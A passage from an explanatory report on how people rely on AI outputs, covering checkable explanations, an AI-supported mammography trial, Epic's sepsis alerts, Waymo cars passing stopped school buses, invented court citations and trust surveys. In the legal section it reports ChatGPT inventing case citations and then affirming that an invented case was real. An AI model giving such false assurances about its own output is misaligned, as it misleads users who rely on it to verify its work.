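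An explanation can be useful by making a model's answer easier to check. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not a prime number. To check this from scratch, the user would have to try one divisor after another. If the model explains that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the user can confirm the claim with one multiplication, without trusting the model or knowing how it found the factors.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, by contrast, a reader had to read the whole review to know whether the highlighted words were typical of it. The researchers note that someone might stop at a positive first sentence and miss a negative ending. The book reviews are a partial exception to the overall result, because explaining the model's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned from obvious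 errors to rely on the model less. This supports the view that people resist a bad explanation when they can check the answer, but not the view that the explanation made checking easier.

The apartment experiments show that the hypothesis needs a condition. A check is useful only if it compares the answer with something that doesn't depend on the model's mistake, such as a buyer's sense of what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment. The visible weights made it easy to multiply the number of bathrooms by \$350,000 and confirm that the model had followed its formula. But the mistake was in the formula, so confirming the arithmetic gave no reason to doubt the price.

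Palod and colleagues' results offer a rough test of this hypothesis, because participants said before each answer whether they could solve the problem. Those who thought they might solve it with more time judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 61% to 64% of the time with a one-sided argument, a full trace or arguments on both sides. These participants might be able to follow a step and see that it fails. Among those who could not solve the problem, the same explanations raised accuracy from 47% to between 51% and 59%. The summary, which leaves out most of the steps, was the only explanation that helped the first group less than the second. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the groups are small and the researchers did not design the study to compare them.

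The sleep study fits less well. Its explanations pointed specialists to particular signals they were trained to examine, and the specialists rated the explained suggestions as easier to check. But they took about twice as long with explanations. The median time was 66 minutes instead of 38 for review, and 36 instead of 18 when the model helped from the start. The study required participants to engage with the explanations, and they got faster with practice, so the extra time might shrink in ordinary use. If the explanations did improve the specialists' work, they may have done so by making them look longer rather than saving them effort. A sleep laboratory would have to decide whether the improvement justified spending nearly half an hour more on each review of about three hours of sleep.

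Links to sources are a more direct way to give users an independent check, because they can open a source and compare the model's claim with a text it did not write. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Sources are little help with a prediction such as a patient's risk of death, because no document contains the answer.

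## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys

Participants in an online experiment risk a few dollars when they rely on a model's answer, but a radiologist who relies on a model may miss a cancer, and a passenger in a driverless taxi may be injured. Records of systems in use show what happens when mistakes can cause serious harm, but the people who keep the records seldom control who uses the model or on which cases.

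### A risk score that decides how many radiologists look

European breast-screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether a model could pick out the few mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

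*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them.

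This works like the abstention rule, with a second reading instead of a referral, but the score is a rank, not a probability. The system was meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. In the trial only 7.2% scored 10, so even the ranks were not exactly right for these women.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
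| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from the trial's final results (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This whole range is below the limit of 20% higher that the researchers had set in advance. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure, with 44% fewer readings, is not much worse than double reading on this outcome,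 but not that it is better.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably not about to cause symptoms. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may still help, but others might never have caused harm. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly, although 21 were of subtypes with a poorer outlook. The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were harmless, because finding a harmless cancer also raises that measure.

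The trial also doesn't show that the routing led radiologists to the extra cancers. Taking away a second reader can't by itself reveal a tumor, so the radiologists probably found them because of the marks and the visible scores. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't simply follow the scores, since they were told to call back every woman in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of that group.

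The model's strengths overlap with those of the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to Norwegian records. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. No reader could find all the interval cancers, because some are not yet visible at screening. A random score would have flagged only about a tenth of them, so the model can help with cancers that people miss. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers, so on these figures the update improved detection only of cancers that radiologists already find.

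A Spanish trial went further and had no person read the low-risk examinations. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and they found 15.2% more cancers, but they recalled 14.8% more women, an increase that exceeded the trial's limit. The extra recalls presumably came from the examinations that people read, since those with low scores did not lead to recalls. With three-dimensional images, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

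It is also unclear how well the Swedish result carries over to other programs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, notes that only one randomized trial, in one country and with one AI system, supported higher detection. Across the studies it reviewed, models working alone had an average AUROC of about 0.89, but a new program could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. England is now running a larger trial, described in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, with nearly 700,000 women, 30 sites and four AI systems. A specialist will still see every scan.

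### A sepsis alert with many false alarms

American hospitals adopted a model for sepsis with much less evidence. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, built a model that rescores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

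Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Alerts could help most when doctors had not yet acted, but the model identified only 183 such patients out of 2,552 with sepsis.

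The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. As with the asthma patients, the records reflected the care people received as well as how ill they were. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not unique to one hospital.

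In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new model did better than the old one at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But when they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours is counted, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

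These figures are compatible because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was highest, about 18 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. The model flagged about 11 of those 18 and 4% of the other 982, or 39 false alarms. In Oregon the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but sepsis was more than three times as common and a larger share of alerts were correct. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely adopt another hospital's threshold.

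Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Under the most favorable of three definitions of sepsis, treating the scores as probabilities gave a calibration error of 0.05, an average gap of five percentage points between predicted and observed rates. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis by that definition, so the average gap was larger than the average risk.

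It is unclear how well the new model detects sepsis before doctors suspect it. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing anyone its scores. When they kept only the scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, a common sign that doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar correction and found a drop of only one to three points. In their hospitals, though, staff saw the alerts. An alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, making the alert appear correct. The overall sepsis rate didn't change after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably modest.

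By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original. The two 2026 studies measured how well the model sorts patients, but not whether its alerts saved lives. The Swedish trial, in contrast, also compared what happened to the women afterwards.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo employees, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo chose the comparison, and human crashes are hard to count because many go unreported,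 but errors from these sources would have to be very large to reverse the result. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance, which is too short to compare death rates.

Waymo's self-driving cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company traced part of the problem to software that could let a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on November 17, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month.

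The fix may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began to review the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer had earlier said the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents then under investigation had involved a collision.

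People also make the mistake of passing a school bus that is loading students, as an incident on January 12, 2026, shows. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus.

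In that case the car stopped and referred the decision to a person, as a model should when it is unsure, but the person was wrong. The abstention rule depends on a reliable reviewer, and this one was hundreds of miles away, judging a scene that the car had already been treating with caution. This is one of many cases, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause of the others.

People can reach opposite verdicts from this record, partly because they are counting different things. A crash rate leaves out violations that don't end in a crash, so cars could put children in serious danger each time they passed a stopped bus and the rate wouldn't rise until one of them hit a child. But the count of 19 violations means little without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass buses under the same conditions.

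A better reason to take the odd cases seriously is that the cars share software. When a person drives past a school bus, we learn about that driver, but if a Waymo car does it because of its software, the rest of the fleet will make the same mistake under the same conditions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Shared software also makes the mistake easier to correct, since one update reaches every car, though the first update seems not to have solved this problem.

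People may also infer too much from a machine's mistake. A human driver who stops for a bus and then sets off while a child is crossing is probably careless in other ways, but a self-driving car that does this may be excellent at everything else. Parents lost more confidence in the chatbot Dewey after strange mistakes than after understandable ones, and the bus incidents could have a similar effect on passengers.

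Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools only while students were arriving and leaving. The district was treating the cars as unreliable in one kind of situation, without disputing their average performance. That is appropriate reliance if the fault is confined to school buses.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can easily check whether the cases cited in a document written with a language model exist, but some don't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT itself whether it was real, and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm \$5,000.

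Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It held more than 500 cases worldwide by November 2025 and has kept growing. The cases involve both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

The count proves that people sign documents with confident errors in them, even when they risk a fine and public embarrassment, but it doesn't show how often they do so. Suppose 500 filings contained invented cases. That would be one in 20 if people had used AI to write 10,000 filings, but one in 2,000 if they had used it for a million. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, since most don't tell the court how they wrote a document. The count is also too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out invented cases that neither the other side nor the judge noticed. A rising count could mean that lawyers are getting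 more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have learned to look for invented cases.

Tests of legal software can measure an error rate because the number of questions is known. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to 2024 versions of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that the tools gave false information in between 17% and 33% of cases. These figures don't measure how often lawyers filed false information. Lawyers may have caught most such errors before filing, and court records don't include the citations they checked and deleted.

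### What surveys of trust measure

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes.

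The 66% is the share of people who admit to having skipped a check, not the share of answers that go unchecked. Someone who checks 95% of a chatbot's answers has more than a 90% chance of skipping at least one check in 50 answers, so careful and careless users can give the same survey response. People also forget, and some won't admit to a habit their employer forbids.

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results said they had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot. Pew also recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in March 2025, with their consent. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on one of its sources about 1% of the time. This suggests that links to sources seldom lead people to check a summary. It doesn't show that people believed the summaries whose sources they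 didn't open, because many searches are trivial and a reader who distrusts a summary may click on an ordinary search result instead.

Answers also depend on whom people are asked to trust. Gallup, working with Bentley University, has repeatedly asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2025, 31% said "some" or "a lot", up from 21% in 2023. This figure and the 46% from Melbourne measure different things, because a person could think that a model is very accurate and still expect a company to misuse it.

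All of these surveys measure attitudes, and we can't judge whether people trust AI too much or too little without knowing what the systems can do. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Either group could be closer to the truth, or both could be right about the systems they use. The term "AI systems" covers spam filters, chatbots and the sepsis alert, which the same person should trust to different degrees. Surveys are also poor evidence of how much people rely on AI.

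### Who gets the blame for a medical error

Survey experiments can isolate one cause of an attitude by changing a single detail of a story. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented 2,000 US adults with a story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. People judged the doctor more leniently for following a recommendation of standard care, but they were not similarly lenient when the doctor rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care instead.

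Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality. When it was a brain bleed, 50.0% of jurors sided with the patient if an AI system had also missed it, compared with 72.9% if the AI had caught it. For a lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Jurors were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This is reasonable, because even a radiologist with good judgment will sometimes dismiss a correct alarm from a system that raises many false ones.

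Jurors in such a study know that the patient was ill, read a few paragraphs and award no real damages, so the percentages may not match verdicts in court. Even so, the results suggest that radiologists face a legal pressure that accuracy tests don't measure. The Swedish radiologists kept false alarms down by dismissing most of the images that the model rated most suspicious. A radiologist who expects to face a jury for each cancer she dismisses this way has a reason to call the patient back whenever the model flags an image, even if she thinks the model is wrong.
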